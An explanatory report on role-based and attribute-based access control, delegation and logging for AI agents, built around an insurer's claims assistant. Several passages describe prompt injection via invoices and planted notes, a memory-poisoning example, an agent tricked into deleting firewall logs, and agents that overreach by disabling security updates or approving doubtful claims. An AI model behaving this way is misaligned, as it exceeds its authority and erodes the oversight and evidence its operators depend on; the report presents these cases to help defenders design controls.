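# Role-based access control and complete logging for AI systems

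## What access control and logging are meant to protect

Access control determines which people and programs may do what in a computer system, and logging records what they did. Both practices are decades older than today's AI systems, and several governments now advise organisations to apply them to the AI systems they run. A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading a claim file. A principal is any person, program or AI agent that can hold permissions. Under role-based access control (RBAC), principals get permissions only through their roles, and each role is a named set of permissions that matches a job. An audit log records who or what performed which operation, when, under whose authority and with what result.

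AI systems complicate access control and logging because they contain parts that older software lacks, and because some of them act on their own. An AI agent is an AI model that is connected to tools and can choose and carry out actions in several steps. The organisation has to protect the agent and also treat it as a principal that needs its own permissions.

Suppose an insurer gives its staff an AI claims assistant. Claims handlers type requests into a chat window, and the assistant reads claim files, looks up policies, drafts letters to claimants and proposes payments.

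### The parts of a deployed AI system

Behind the chat window sit at least seven things that someone might read, change or misuse.

| Part | What it is | What could go wrong at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learned in training, which determine its output | A thief who copies the file has the model; someone who swaps the file changes every answer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation | A reader learns the insurer's settlement rules; an editor deletes the line that sends large claims to a person |
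| Safety filters | Separate checks on what enters and leaves the model | Someone turns a filter off, and medical details slip into letters to third parties |
| Connected data | Claim files, policies, medical reports | A snoop reads about a claimant's illness; a false entry leads to a wrong payment |
| Tools | Programs the assistant can operate, such as email and payments | Money or letters go out that nobody approved |
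| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens with which people and programs prove who they are | Whoever holds a copy can act in the owner's name |
| Logs | The record of all of the above | A reader finds years of private conversations; a deletion removes the evidence |

How much each part of an AI system matters depends on who runs it. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, calls the model's weights "a particularly critical component to protect" because they embody the computing power, data and engineering that went into training. That concerns whoever holds the weights, but an insurer that rents a model over the internet never has them, and most of its exposure lies in the data, the tools and the credentials. The guidance also lists data sources, encryption keys, logs and programming interfaces as things to secure. It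 does not mention system prompts or safety filters by name, though its advice to watch configuration settings for unauthorised changes seems to cover both.

AI agents add to the list of things to protect. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from May 2026, describes an agent system as a language model with external tools, external data sources, planning workflows and memory, which is information the agent carries from one step or task to the next. If someone plants a false note in the claims assistant's memory ("this repair shop needs no second quote"), the error can reappear in unrelated claims.

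### Authentication, authorisation and accounting

When a handler asks the assistant for the medical report on a claim, three separate steps determine what happens, though people often treat them as one.

Authentication establishes who is asking. The handler signs in with a password and a security key, and the system ties the session to her account. Authorisation establishes whether she may read the report she requests, which depends on whether one of her roles includes that permission. Accounting records the outcome, including a refusal, with the account, the file and the time.

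Each step relies on the one before it. If a stranger has signed in as the handler, the authorisation check will give the stranger the handler's permissions, and the log will name an innocent employee. An otherwise accurate log can therefore be wrong about who acted, which is the fact an investigator most wants. The insurer may also know exactly who is asking and still let her read every file in the building, because nobody decided which ones she needs.

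When an AI agent acts for someone, both the agent and the person need to be identified. The handler makes the request, but the assistant sends the tool call, which is an AI agent's request to another program, such as a database query or a payment. The database needs to be able to identify the assistant as the sender, and the log needs to record that the assistant was acting for the handler. Agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials, and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) explains that an organisation then cannot tell what acted, for whom or with what authority. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

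### Prevention, detection and least privilege

Access control blocks unauthorised actions before they happen. If the assistant has no permission to make payments, a payment request fails. A log entry cannot block an action, but it allows detection if someone monitors the system. Monitoring means examining logs and live activity to find behaviour that calls for a response. An insurer that records everything but examines none of it will learn about a fraud only when a claimant complains.

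Logging also deters misuse, at least when staff know about it. A claims handler may decide not to look up a neighbour's injury claim if she knows the log will record her name. This deterrent works on people who could lose their jobs, but much less well on an outsider acting under someone else's name, and there is no good reason to count on it with an AI agent.

The insurer needs logging as well as access control because access control blocks only what someone thought to forbid. Handlers must be able to read claim files, so a handler who opens three hundred in an afternoon passes every access check, and only the log shows the pattern. The insurer still needs access control because logging a fraudulent transfer does not prevent it or recover the money.

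They are connected by least privilege, the rule that a principal holds only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. To draft a letter, the claims assistant needs to read one open claim. It does not need access to other claims or the power to change a policy, and it no longer needs access to that claim once the letter is done. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. They argue that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. If the insurer's assistant goes wrong for any reason, its permissions roughly limit the damage it can do.

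Following the principle is less convenient. In one scenario the agencies describe, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. Even the tightest permissions can't prevent every error, because an assistant whose job is to pay small claims can still pay the wrong ones.

### Outsiders, insiders and agents that overreach

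The people and programs that might do harm differ in their access to the system, so a control that stops one may be useless against another.

An outsider with stolen credentials has no access of their own but can impersonate a trusted user or program. For example, a thief might obtain the key that the claims assistant uses to sign in to the payment system. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, agents are exposed to this when organisations leave such keys unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Authentication counters the threat by using keys that expire quickly for programs and requiring a second proof of identity from people. If authentication fails, authorisation won't stop the thief, because the account has the necessary permission. Least privilege then limits the loss, and monitoring has to detect the intrusion from an odd pattern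 of payments, because every log entry carries a trusted name.

An insider has authenticated legitimately and has real permissions. The most powerful insider is an administrator, who can change the AI system, its permissions, its safeguards or its logs. At the insurer, an administrator might switch off the filter on outgoing letters and delete the log entry that records the change. The defense is to divide powers so that whoever can change a safeguard cannot also erase the record of the change, and to have someone else read the log.

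Ordinary insiders can also use an agent to do things they lack permission to do themselves. The agencies describe an employee outside the IT group who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to delete logs, which installing patches does not require, and because nothing checks whether the employee has the authority to ask.

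An AI agent can act beyond its task without anyone intending harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they force a restart. Similarly, the insurer's assistant, told to clear a backlog, might mark doubtful claims as approved. Authentication doesn't help in this case, because the right agent has signed in correctly. Authorisation helps because an assistant that can propose approvals but not grant them has to leave the doubtful claims to a person. Monitoring has to cover whatever harm the agent can still do within its permissions.

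US agencies officially named this last kind of event a "control incident" in October 2026. The National Law Review reports that NIST and two partner agencies define it as an incident in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set to bound the task or ensure human oversight. It differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident in that the system is the source rather than the target.

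The word "uninstructed" in the October definition excludes prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. For example, a claimant might hide a sentence in a repair invoice telling the assistant to approve the claim. Under the definition, the resulting approval counts as instructed, though by an adversary. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga calls this a blind spot. Mitiga sells security to the companies left out, but the criticism is correct. The distinction matters less for access control than for an investigator, because an assistant without permission to approve claims can't approve one, whether the idea came from an invoice or from the assistant's own pursuit of its goal.

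### Where the advice comes from

Three government documents supply most of the recommendations, and they address rather different readers.

In April 2024, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance for organisations that take an AI system someone else developed and run it on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially in "high-threat, high-value environments". The guidance excludes organisations that only use a system another company has deployed, so it covers an insurer that hosts its own copy of a model but not one that subscribes to a vendor's finished assistant. It does not discuss AI agents.

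The same agencies, without the FBI, filled that gap two years later. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-authored with the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British centres. It is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and covers those who design and develop agents as well as those who run them. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts over 100 recommendations in the guidance's 30 pages. One is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The claims assistant handles medical reports, which are sensitive, so an insurer that deploys it is relying on the agencies' controls for a use they advise against.

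In the newest of the three, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (16 October 2026), NIST, the NSA and CISA set out ten practices. The National Law Review calls the document the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents, but this overlooks the May guidance. The October document is mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes a CISA statement that mentions in particular unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, so the insurer can borrow from them, but a measure designed for a laboratory may not suit a claims department.

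All three documents are voluntary. NIST says this explicitly about the October practices, and the two earlier documents consist of recommendations, which the 2024 document tells readers to adapt to their own uses and threats. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review still expect the October practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, though they cite no case.

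"Super intelligence" in the October title means AI, though elsewhere the term usually means an AI far more capable than any human. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order's text, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026), does not require them to alter earlier documents. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one and that the order places no duties on private parties. So an "SI agent" in a recent US document is an AI agent, and the NSA centre called the Artificial Intelligence Security Center in the 2024 guidance is called the Super Intelligence Security Center in October 2026.

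### What "best practice" means

The agencies present much of this advice as "best practices", a term for advice that people with relevant experience agree on. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* (2026) says the October document draws on existing NIST frameworks for handling security incidents, NIST's experience of testing advanced models, and feedback from a task group of its AI consortium. That is a respectable basis, because AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks, and much of what experts know about protecting those also applies to AI systems.

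The May 2026 guidance concedes that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always translate well to autonomous agents. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all the principles for agent identity it published in October. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (2026) reports that, after a workshop that drew more than 400 participants, NIST also plans to revise its main guidance on incident response to account for AI.

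Agreement about least privilege does not show how much effect it has on AI systems. Measuring that would require comparing similar organisations with and without it and counting the incidents and losses in each group. The 2024 guidance says its steps can "significantly reduce the risks" but gives no figure, so any evidence has to come from breach surveys and the incidents of 2026.

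## How roles and permissions work

Least privilege is tedious to apply one person at a time. If an insurer has 200 claims handlers and each needs 30 permissions, someone has to make 6,000 grants and revisit them whenever a handler joins, leaves or changes jobs. Role-based access control reduces this work by granting permissions to roles and then assigning people to those roles. The insurer grants the 30 permissions to the claims handler role once and assigns 200 people to it, which takes 230 entries.

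### Where the model came from

In the early 1990s, the best-known US standard for computer security recognised two kinds of access control. Discretionary access control lets whoever controls a file decide who else may use it. Mandatory access control compares a label on the file, such as "secret", with the reader's clearance, which suits armed forces. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, argued that companies and civilian agencies needed something else. Their employees mostly do not own the information they work with, so it makes little sense to let them grant others access to it. For example, a hospital lets a doctor prescribe medicine, but the doctor cannot pass that power to a nurse. A bank or a hospital may also care less about who can read a record than about who can change it, and how.

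Ferraiolo and Kuhn, at NIST, proposed that access should depend on a person's function in the organisation. Under their rules, a person can act in the system only while in a role. The organisation must have authorised the person to take on that role, and people in that role to perform the action.

Researchers and software vendors later built many variants, often using different words for the same thing. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) organized the ideas into a family of four models, from a bare minimum to a version with hierarchies and constraints. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) then set out a common definition based on the earlier models and commercial products. According to NIST, its model became an American national standard on 11 February 2004.

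### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

In these papers, "user" means a principal. Sandhu and colleagues restrict the term to human beings for simplicity but note that it could include "intelligent autonomous agents", so an AI agent can hold a role too. In the formal notation, a permission is a pair, such as (read, claim file). A session is a period of work in which one user activates some or all of their roles.

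Two lists connect users, roles and permissions. The user assignment (UA) pairs users with roles, and the permission assignment (PA) pairs permissions with roles. A claims handler can hold several roles, and several roles can include permission to read a claim file.

The system allows a request if and only if some role active in the session carries that permission. In symbols, for a session *s*, an operation *op* and an object *obj*:

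allow(*s*, *op*, *obj*) ⇔ there is a role *r* in roles(*s*) such that ((*op*, *obj*), *r*) ∈ PA

Here roles(*s*) is the set of roles active in the session, and UA must assign each of them to the user. A user with two active roles has the permissions of both, and neither role can remove a permission that the other grants. The system allows a request if at least one active role permits it and refuses it otherwise.

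A role grants permissions only while the user has it activated. A supervisor can therefore process routine claims in the handler role and activate the supervisor role only when a large payment needs approval. This supports least privilege, although in the base model users alone decide which of their roles to activate.

The 1992 version allowed a person only one active role at a time. Its rule also said "only if", where the 2001 rule says "if and only if", so a system could still refuse an action included in the person's role. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a trainee who has the supervisor role but may use only some of its permissions.

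A role hierarchy avoids repetition by letting senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. If the supervisor role is senior to the handler role, supervisors get every handler permission, and the insurer lists only the extra ones. The hierarchy is a partial order, meaning that each role inherits its own permissions, inheritance carries through any number of levels, and two different roles cannot inherit from each other. With a hierarchy, the rule also includes the permissions of every role junior to an active one.

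The company's organisation chart is a poor template for a role hierarchy, because a senior manager may not need the permissions that junior staff have. Sandhu and colleagues describe test engineers who want to keep unfinished work from their project supervisor. The paper's solution is to give the engineers a private role whose permissions the supervisor's role does not inherit.

Constraints rule out certain combinations of roles. In the 2001 proposal, a static constraint consists of a set of roles and a number *n*, and nobody may hold *n* or more roles from the set. If the set contains the roles for requesting and approving expenditure, and *n* is 2, nobody can hold both. A dynamic constraint has the same form but applies only to the roles active in a session. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a cashier who is also authorised to act as a cashier supervisor. To act as supervisor,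 she must first drop the cashier role, which forces her to close the cash drawer. At the insurer, a constraint could stop one person from both editing the assistant's instructions and keeping the log of the edits.

### The claims assistant's permission table

Suppose the insurer now lets its assistant approve payments of up to $500 as well as propose them. Each tool call runs in the session of the person who made the request, so the assistant can do only what that person's active roles allow.

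FINOS's *Role-Based Access Control for AI Data*, guidance for financial institutions, recommends a matrix that maps each role to categories of data and levels of access. The insurer's matrix might look like this, where a dash means no access.

| Role | Claim files | Letters | Payments | System prompt | Model | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Read | Draft, send | Approve up to $500 | – | Query | – |
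| Supervisor | Read, reassign | Draft, send | Approve up to $10,000 | – | Query | – |
| Prompt editor | – | – | – | Read, edit | Query a test copy | – |
| Model engineer | – | – | – | Read | Install, configure, query a test copy | – |
| Log custodian | – | – | – | – | – | Store, back up |
| Auditor | – | – | – | Read | – | Read |

The two payment limits are separate permissions. Sandhu and colleagues favour permissions of this kind, such as "credit" or "debit" on an account, over the bare "read" and "write" of an operating system. General permission to write to the payments database would cover both a $40 windscreen repair and a $400,000 fire claim.

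Much of the protection comes from the permissions each role lacks, which are marked with dashes. The prompt editor works on the assistant's instructions and can test them on invented claims, so she doesn't need to see real ones. The model engineer can install a new version of the model but can't rewrite its instructions. Microsoft recommends a finer division for organisations that build their own models, with separate people to develop a model, review its security and put it into use. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* would also restrict who can start or change a model's training. An insurer that rents its model has no training to protect and can probably manage with one engineering role.

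The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners asks organisations to distinguish users from administrators. Here, handlers and supervisors are ordinary users, while the prompt editor, the model engineer and the log custodian are administrators. The auditor has read-only access. Sandhu and colleagues treat editing roles and assignments as a separate class of permission that only dedicated administrative roles can hold, so none of these six roles can change the table.

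### An allowed request and a refused one

Two components apply the permission table. The policy decision point decides whether a request is permitted, and the policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes both from a policy administration point, where people write the rules. At the insurer, the enforcement points are gateways in front of the claims database and the payment system. The decision point is a small program with access to the permission table and the list of active sessions.

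Suppose a handler has signed in with only the handler role active. She asks the assistant to summarise the medical report on claim 4417, a motor claim. The model produces a tool call to read the file. The gateway in front of the claims database holds the call and checks it with the decision point. Her session includes the handler role, which carries the permission to read claim files, so the decision point allows the call. The gateway then passes the call to the database, and the assistant receives the report.

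She then asks the assistant to settle the claim for $2,400. The model may well produce a tool call to approve the payment, since a language model has no reliable knowledge of her limit. The gateway in front of the payment system checks the call with the same decision point, which denies it because her only active role, handler, allows approvals only up to $500. The gateway blocks the call, and the refusal is logged. If she also held the supervisor role and activated it, the same request would succeed.

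In both cases the model only proposes an action. Surapani and colleagues stress that a model's decision to use a tool does not authorise the action, and that the surrounding system must still decide whether to allow it and enforce that decision. The insurer could write "never approve more than $500" into the system prompt to reduce the number of requests the gateway has to refuse, but it would still need the gateway because the model might not follow the instruction. The table applies only to requests that pass through the gateway, so it would have no effect if the assistant had a second connection to the payment system that bypassed the gateway.

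### The same request under other models

The handler role in the table has permission to read all claim files. Suppose the handler's neighbour has had a fall and claimed on his home insurance. The handler works in the motor department and has no reason to see that claim, but the decision point would let her read it, just as it would let her read claim 4417. Three other kinds of access control would treat the two requests differently.

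Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request by applying rules to facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. The insurer might write a rule that lets handlers read a claim file only if it belongs to their department and they are on shift. The handler could then read claim 4417 during her working hours but not at midnight, and she couldn't read the neighbour's claim because it belongs to the home department. In *Adding Attributes to Role Based Access Control*, Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) give time of day as an example of a fact that roles alone may handle badly, because it changes while a person's job stays the same.

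Relationship-based access control looks for a connection between the requester and the resource, such as ownership or membership. The claims system records which handler is responsible for each claim, and the rule might allow access only to that handler and her supervisor. She can read claim 4417 because it is on her caseload, but she can't read the neighbour's claim, which is not. This rule would protect the neighbour's claim even if it were a motor claim, which the department rule would have let her read.

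A capability is an unforgeable token that grants its holder the right to do something. When the handler is assigned claim 4417, she receives a token for reading that file, and the database checks the token without looking up her job. She can't read the neighbour's file because she has no token for it. Capabilities suit delegation because she can give the assistant a narrower token than her own, perhaps one that covers only the medical report and expires in ten minutes. Surapani and colleagues call this narrowing "attenuation". But capabilities make reviews harder, because the insurer has to trace every token to find out who can read a file.

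### When roles multiply

The insurer could also solve the neighbour problem by splitting the "claims handler" role into "motor handler" and "home handler". That works for one distinction, but the number of roles grows quickly with several, because each new distinction multiplies it.

Imagine that the insurer's AI work involves 6 jobs, 8 projects and 3 environments (development, testing and live use). Its data falls into 4 levels of sensitivity, for which FINOS gives the examples public, internal, confidential and highly restricted. If the right permissions depend on all four facts, the insurer may need a role for every combination:

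6 × 8 × 3 × 4 = 576 roles

A ninth project would add another 72 roles. Kuhn and colleagues call this a role explosion and warn that a large organisation may need thousands of roles.

Creating 21 roles, one for each job, project, environment and level, would not be enough, because a person who holds one of each kind gets every permission that any of those roles carries. Someone with the roles "model engineer" and "project 5" could also do whatever model engineers may do on the other seven projects. The insurer wants to grant only the permissions that a model engineer on project 5 should have, so under the basic rule it has to create a role for that combination.

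ABAC can express the same policy in one rule over four attributes. A request succeeds if the requester's job permits the operation and the requester belongs to the resource's project, is approved for the resource's environment, and is cleared for its sensitivity level. Adding a ninth project then requires correct labels on its files and members, but no new rule.

This probably explains much of why the 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends RBAC "or preferably" ABAC "where feasible", though they do not give their reasons. Roles multiply when a system has many datasets of differing sensitivity and several copies of a model at different stages of testing, as AI systems tend to.

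ABAC works only if the attributes are accurate. If the staff directory still lists someone on project 5 months after she left it, the rule will still give her access. Someone also has to label every file with its sensitivity, and a confidential report labeled "internal" will reach the wrong people even if the rule is correct.

Comparing 576 roles with one rule also favors ABAC, since it sets the worst case for roles against the best case for rules. Many of the 576 combinations may have no members, or need the same permissions as another. Kuhn and colleagues point out that ABAC may also need many rules, up to 2ⁿ for *n* attributes. If each attribute has a yes-or-no value and every combination needs its own answer, four attributes require 16 rules and ten require 1,024.

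### The case for keeping roles

Roles make it easier to find out who can do what. To find out who can read claim files, the auditor looks up which roles carry that permission and lists the people who hold them. Under ABAC she would have to test the rule for each employee against each file, and the answer might depend on the time of day. Kuhn and colleagues consider this kind of review critical for organisations that need to know how much risk their employees' access creates. They also report the usual complaints that RBAC's first set of roles is difficult to design and that RBAC adapts badly where work changes fast. NIST describes the opposite problem with ABAC, which "can be easy to set up but complex to manage".

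Some RBAC products cannot list the permissions a role carries. The 2001 proposal requires a system to list the holders of a role and the roles of a person, but it makes the list of a role's permissions optional because many well-accepted systems could not produce one. An insurer that buys a system without this list can see who is a prompt editor but not what prompt editors can do, so the feature is worth checking for before the purchase.

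Role-based decisions are also easier to explain. A handler who can't approve $2,400 will understand that she needs a supervisor. A refusal under the four-attribute rule might result from her job, her project, the environment or her clearance, and any of these could be out of date in the directory.

These advantages shrink as the number of roles grows. An auditor can check six roles in an afternoon but is unlikely to read 576 carefully, and FINOS suggests repeating such reviews quarterly or every six months. RBAC therefore seems the better starting point for the claims assistant, whose users fall into a few stable jobs. ABAC seems the better starting point for the insurer's wider AI work if access there depends on four facts at once.

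The insurer can also combine roles with attributes. Kuhn and colleagues write that attributes could either replace RBAC or make it simpler and more flexible. The handler role could set the most that any handler may do, and a single attribute rule could then limit each handler to claims from her own department. She would need the role to get access, but the role alone would not be enough, as in Ferraiolo and Kuhn's "only if" rule of 1992. The auditor could still read the upper limit of everyone's access from the table, and a handler in the motor department could not open the neighbour's claim.

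### What a permission leaves out

The table gives handlers permission to query the model. A handler might ask it for a plain-language summary of a medical report so that she can write to the claimant. She might also ask which of her claimants seem least likely to complain if the insurer underpays them. Both requests are the same operation on the same model by a person in the same role, so the decision point returns the same decision for both. Sandhu and colleagues treat permissions as "uninterpreted symbols" to some extent, so their access control model does not depend on what an operation involves.

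This mattered less when each program did one thing. Ferraiolo and Kuhn attached permissions to transactions, meaning a program together with the data it uses. A bank teller's deposit and a supervisor's correction can require identical access to the same files, but the bank can control them separately because they are separate programs. Ferraiolo and Kuhn also suggest that designers deal with privacy in an insurance query when they write it. With a chat assistant, the handler writes the query herself, after the designers have finished. The insurer can regain some of the old precision by giving the assistant a tool that approves a small payment on an open claim, instead of one that writes to the payments database, but it can't do the same for the questions people type.

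ABAC does not remove the difficulty. The insurer could add "purpose" as an attribute and require handlers to choose one from a menu, but the rule would check only the handler's selection, which might not be her real reason. Surapani and colleagues find the same gap in the permissions that agents commonly use. A permission such as "files.read" does not specify which task it serves, which documents are relevant, who may receive the results or when the task ends. In their view, turning a request in ordinary language into something that a decision point can check is an unsolved problem.

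Both models also normally judge requests one at a time. If the assistant misreads a policy and approves forty payments of $400, each is within the handler's limit, but the insurer pays out $16,000 in total. Sandhu and colleagues say that controlling sequences of operations is outside the scope of RBAC, though they think other controls could build on RBAC to do this. An attribute rule could refuse further payments once the day's total reached some limit, but only if someone counted the total and supplied it to the decision point. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main gaps in how organisations authorise agents.

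## Whose authority an AI agent uses

When the insurer's claims assistant sends a tool call, the decision point looks up the permissions of the handler who made the request in the insurer's table, because each call runs in her session. Other organisations give an agent its own account. The choice affects what the agent can do and whom the log names.

### Why roles fit agents badly

A role suits a job with a predictable set of operations, but an agent receives a goal and picks the operations itself. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that different paths to the same goal can reach different data and have different effects. Suppose a handler asks the claims assistant whether a roof was damaged before a storm. The assistant could read the current claim, search the claimant's older claims, or send the photographs to another company's image-analysis service,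 which would disclose customer data. A role that permits every path the assistant might choose grants more access than most tasks need.

The same agent also works for many people. Within five minutes it may serve a handler, a supervisor and an auditor, whose roles barely overlap. A role assigned to the agent stays the same whoever makes the request.

Some agents also start other agents. The assistant might pass the photographs to a second agent that needs permissions immediately and stops running a minute later, too fast for an administrator to assign its role by hand. Ibrahim and Li observe in *Overlaying Governance* (2026) that the principal behind an action may then be a person, an agent acting for that person, or an agent that another agent started.

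### Three ways to give an agent authority

An agent can borrow the user's account, share a service account, or have its own identity and act on authority the user delegates to it. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. The table shows what the log might contain after handler 112 asks the assistant to read a claim.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
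| Borrowed user account | Whatever handler 112 can do | Handler 112 read claim 4417 |
| Shared service account | Whatever any user of the assistant might need | Claims service read claim 4417 |
| Own identity, delegated authority | What handler 112 has delegated, within the agent's own limits | Claims assistant, for handler 112, task 88, read claim 4417 |

Letting the agent use the handler's account is simple and keeps the agent within her permissions. Ibrahim and Li call this full delegation and equate it with impersonation. But her account probably also gives access to her email and payslips, which an assistant that drafts letters doesn't need. Her actions and the assistant's also look the same in the log, so if a medical report goes to the wrong address and she says she never sent it, the log can't be used to check her claim.

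A shared service account needs enough permissions for its most powerful user. If supervisors use the assistant to approve payments of $10,000, the account must be able to approve $10,000, so it can also approve a handler's request for $2,400, even if the handler lacks that authority. The assistant's own software can check who is asking, but the payment system receives only the service account's identity and cannot repeat the check. The log doesn't record who made the request or, if several agents share the account, which agent acted.

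The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. The organisation keeps a register of its agents and their roles, and its services reject any agent or key that is not listed. The handler then delegates part of her authority to the agent. Ibrahim and Li list several limits she could attach, including a subset of her files, a condition such as being on the company network, an expiry time, and a maximum number of times agents may pass the authority on. If that maximum is zero, the agent cannot delegate to another agent.

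This third arrangement takes more work to build. Many systems rely on OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without knowing her password. OAuth records the application's permissions in a token, and Ibrahim and Li object that the token's contents stay fixed while circumstances change. A chain of agents would also need tokens nested inside tokens. Ibrahim and Li propose storing delegations in a central graph that the decision point consults at every request, so that withdrawing a delegation takes effect immediately. The insurer would depend on the graph being available and correct.

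### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer rights misuses. The person lacks permission for the action, but the system allows it because it checks only the program's permissions.

In one example from the May 2026 guidance, an organisation gave a software-update agent broad write access to the file systems of company devices. At the request of an employee outside IT, the agent installed a patch and cleaned up the firewall logs. Firewall logs record network connections, so deleting them could remove the evidence of an intrusion.

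The request contains two operations. Suppose that the organisation lets any employee request an approved patch, and that it decides each operation separately.

| | Install approved patch | Delete firewall logs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's permissions | Yes | Yes |
| Employee's permissions | Yes, on request | No |
| Permissions for the patching task | Yes | No |
| Decision by the agent's permissions alone | Allow | Allow |
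| Decision by all three | Allow | Refuse |

If the system checks only the agent's permissions, it allows both operations, because the same write access covers both. If it also checks the employee's permissions, it refuses the deletion.

Employees outside IT usually cannot write to system files, so a strict check of their file permissions would refuse a patch they asked the agent to install. The agent could then install patches only for people who could install them without it. The organisation therefore has to define "request an approved patch" as a separate permission, much as Ferraiolo and Kuhn attached permissions to whole transactions rather than to files.

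The limits on the task matter when the requester is an IT administrator with permission to delete logs. The agent and the administrator then both have that permission, and only the task's limits stop the agent from deleting logs. The administrator may have a good reason to delete old logs, but should have to request it as a separate task.

The organisation could also have avoided the problem by giving the agent less access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Either measure would protect the firewall logs even if the organisation never checked who was asking.

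Audit logs often fail to reveal a confused deputy, because the entries show a trusted program doing something it has permission to do. The agencies say that misuse of their procurement agent produces records that look legitimate, which delays detection.

### The intersection rule

The last row of the table applies the intersection rule, which allows an operation only if the agent, the user and the task all have permission for it. For an agent *a* that works for a user *u* on a task *t*:

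allow(*a*, *u*, *t*, *op*, *obj*) ⇔ (*op*, *obj*) ∈ P(*a*) ∩ P(*u*) ∩ P(*t*)

P stands for each one's set of permissions. The intersection is never larger than the smallest of the three sets, so a user gains no permissions by going through an agent that has more than she does. If the agent starts another agent for part of the work, the new task's permissions must be a subset of the old task's.

Ibrahim and Li base a similar rule on relationships. An agent may use a resource if a user who may use that resource has delegated authority to the agent, the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation, and the resource falls within the scope of the delegation. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent has a session in the engineering department. The agent can read a design folder that belongs to engineering and that Bob may read, until the hour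 ends or someone removes its session.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) adds limits on how often an agent may use a permission. The system compares each call with the user's permissions and with a separate list set by the application. If the user allows two emails and the application allows one, the system refuses the second. A failed attempt still counts towards the limit, because the email may have gone out before the error.

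Such limits can interact in unexpected ways. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task that may delete file A once and file B once. The system tries the permissions in order, first "delete B once", then "delete A once". If someone loosens the first permission to "delete A or B once" and the agent deletes A, the system counts the deletion against that first permission. The agent then can't make its permitted deletion of B, but it can delete A a second time. An insurer that revises its agents' permissions should therefore test complete tasks as well as single requests.

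### What the intersection still allows

A prompt injection can stay within the intersection. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice asks her agent to refund Bob's overpayment of $1,500. The agent reads a note in her transaction history that an attacker named Eve has written in Alice's name, telling it to send $1,500 to Eve. Alice and the agent are each allowed to send money, and the task involves sending $1,500, so the intersection rule will allow the payment to Eve if the permissions do not specify a recipient.

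Preventing this requires checking the call's arguments, the values it contains, such as the recipient and the amount. The insurer could require every payment to go to an account that the claimant confirmed before the repair invoice arrived. The assistant could still take the repair cost from the invoice, but the invoice could not change who gets the money. Zhou and Zhang draw the same distinction between information that may influence a decision and a source with the authority to approve one.

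Agenra tracks where the arguments to an agent's calls come from. In its main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The rules require her address to come from a designated directory and the text to come from a step that removes private fields. If the agent tries to use another address or the unedited report, the call never reaches the mail program.

Those rules were incomplete because they required the text to come out of the editing step but did not require the right report to go into it. An attacker's text that passed through the same step therefore qualified and used up the one permitted release. When Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule about the step's input, the system rejected the attacker's text and still allowed all six legitimate orderings of the work. They acknowledge that the system cannot infer such requirements from what the user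 intends, so someone has to think of each one and write it down.

### Credentials that expire and checks that repeat

A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it. If the assistant's payment token expires after ten minutes, a stolen copy works for at most that long. If the insurer instead changes the token once a year, a copy stolen on a random day works for six months on average. The May 2026 guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, it recommends "just-in-time" credentials, which an agent receives only when it needs them.

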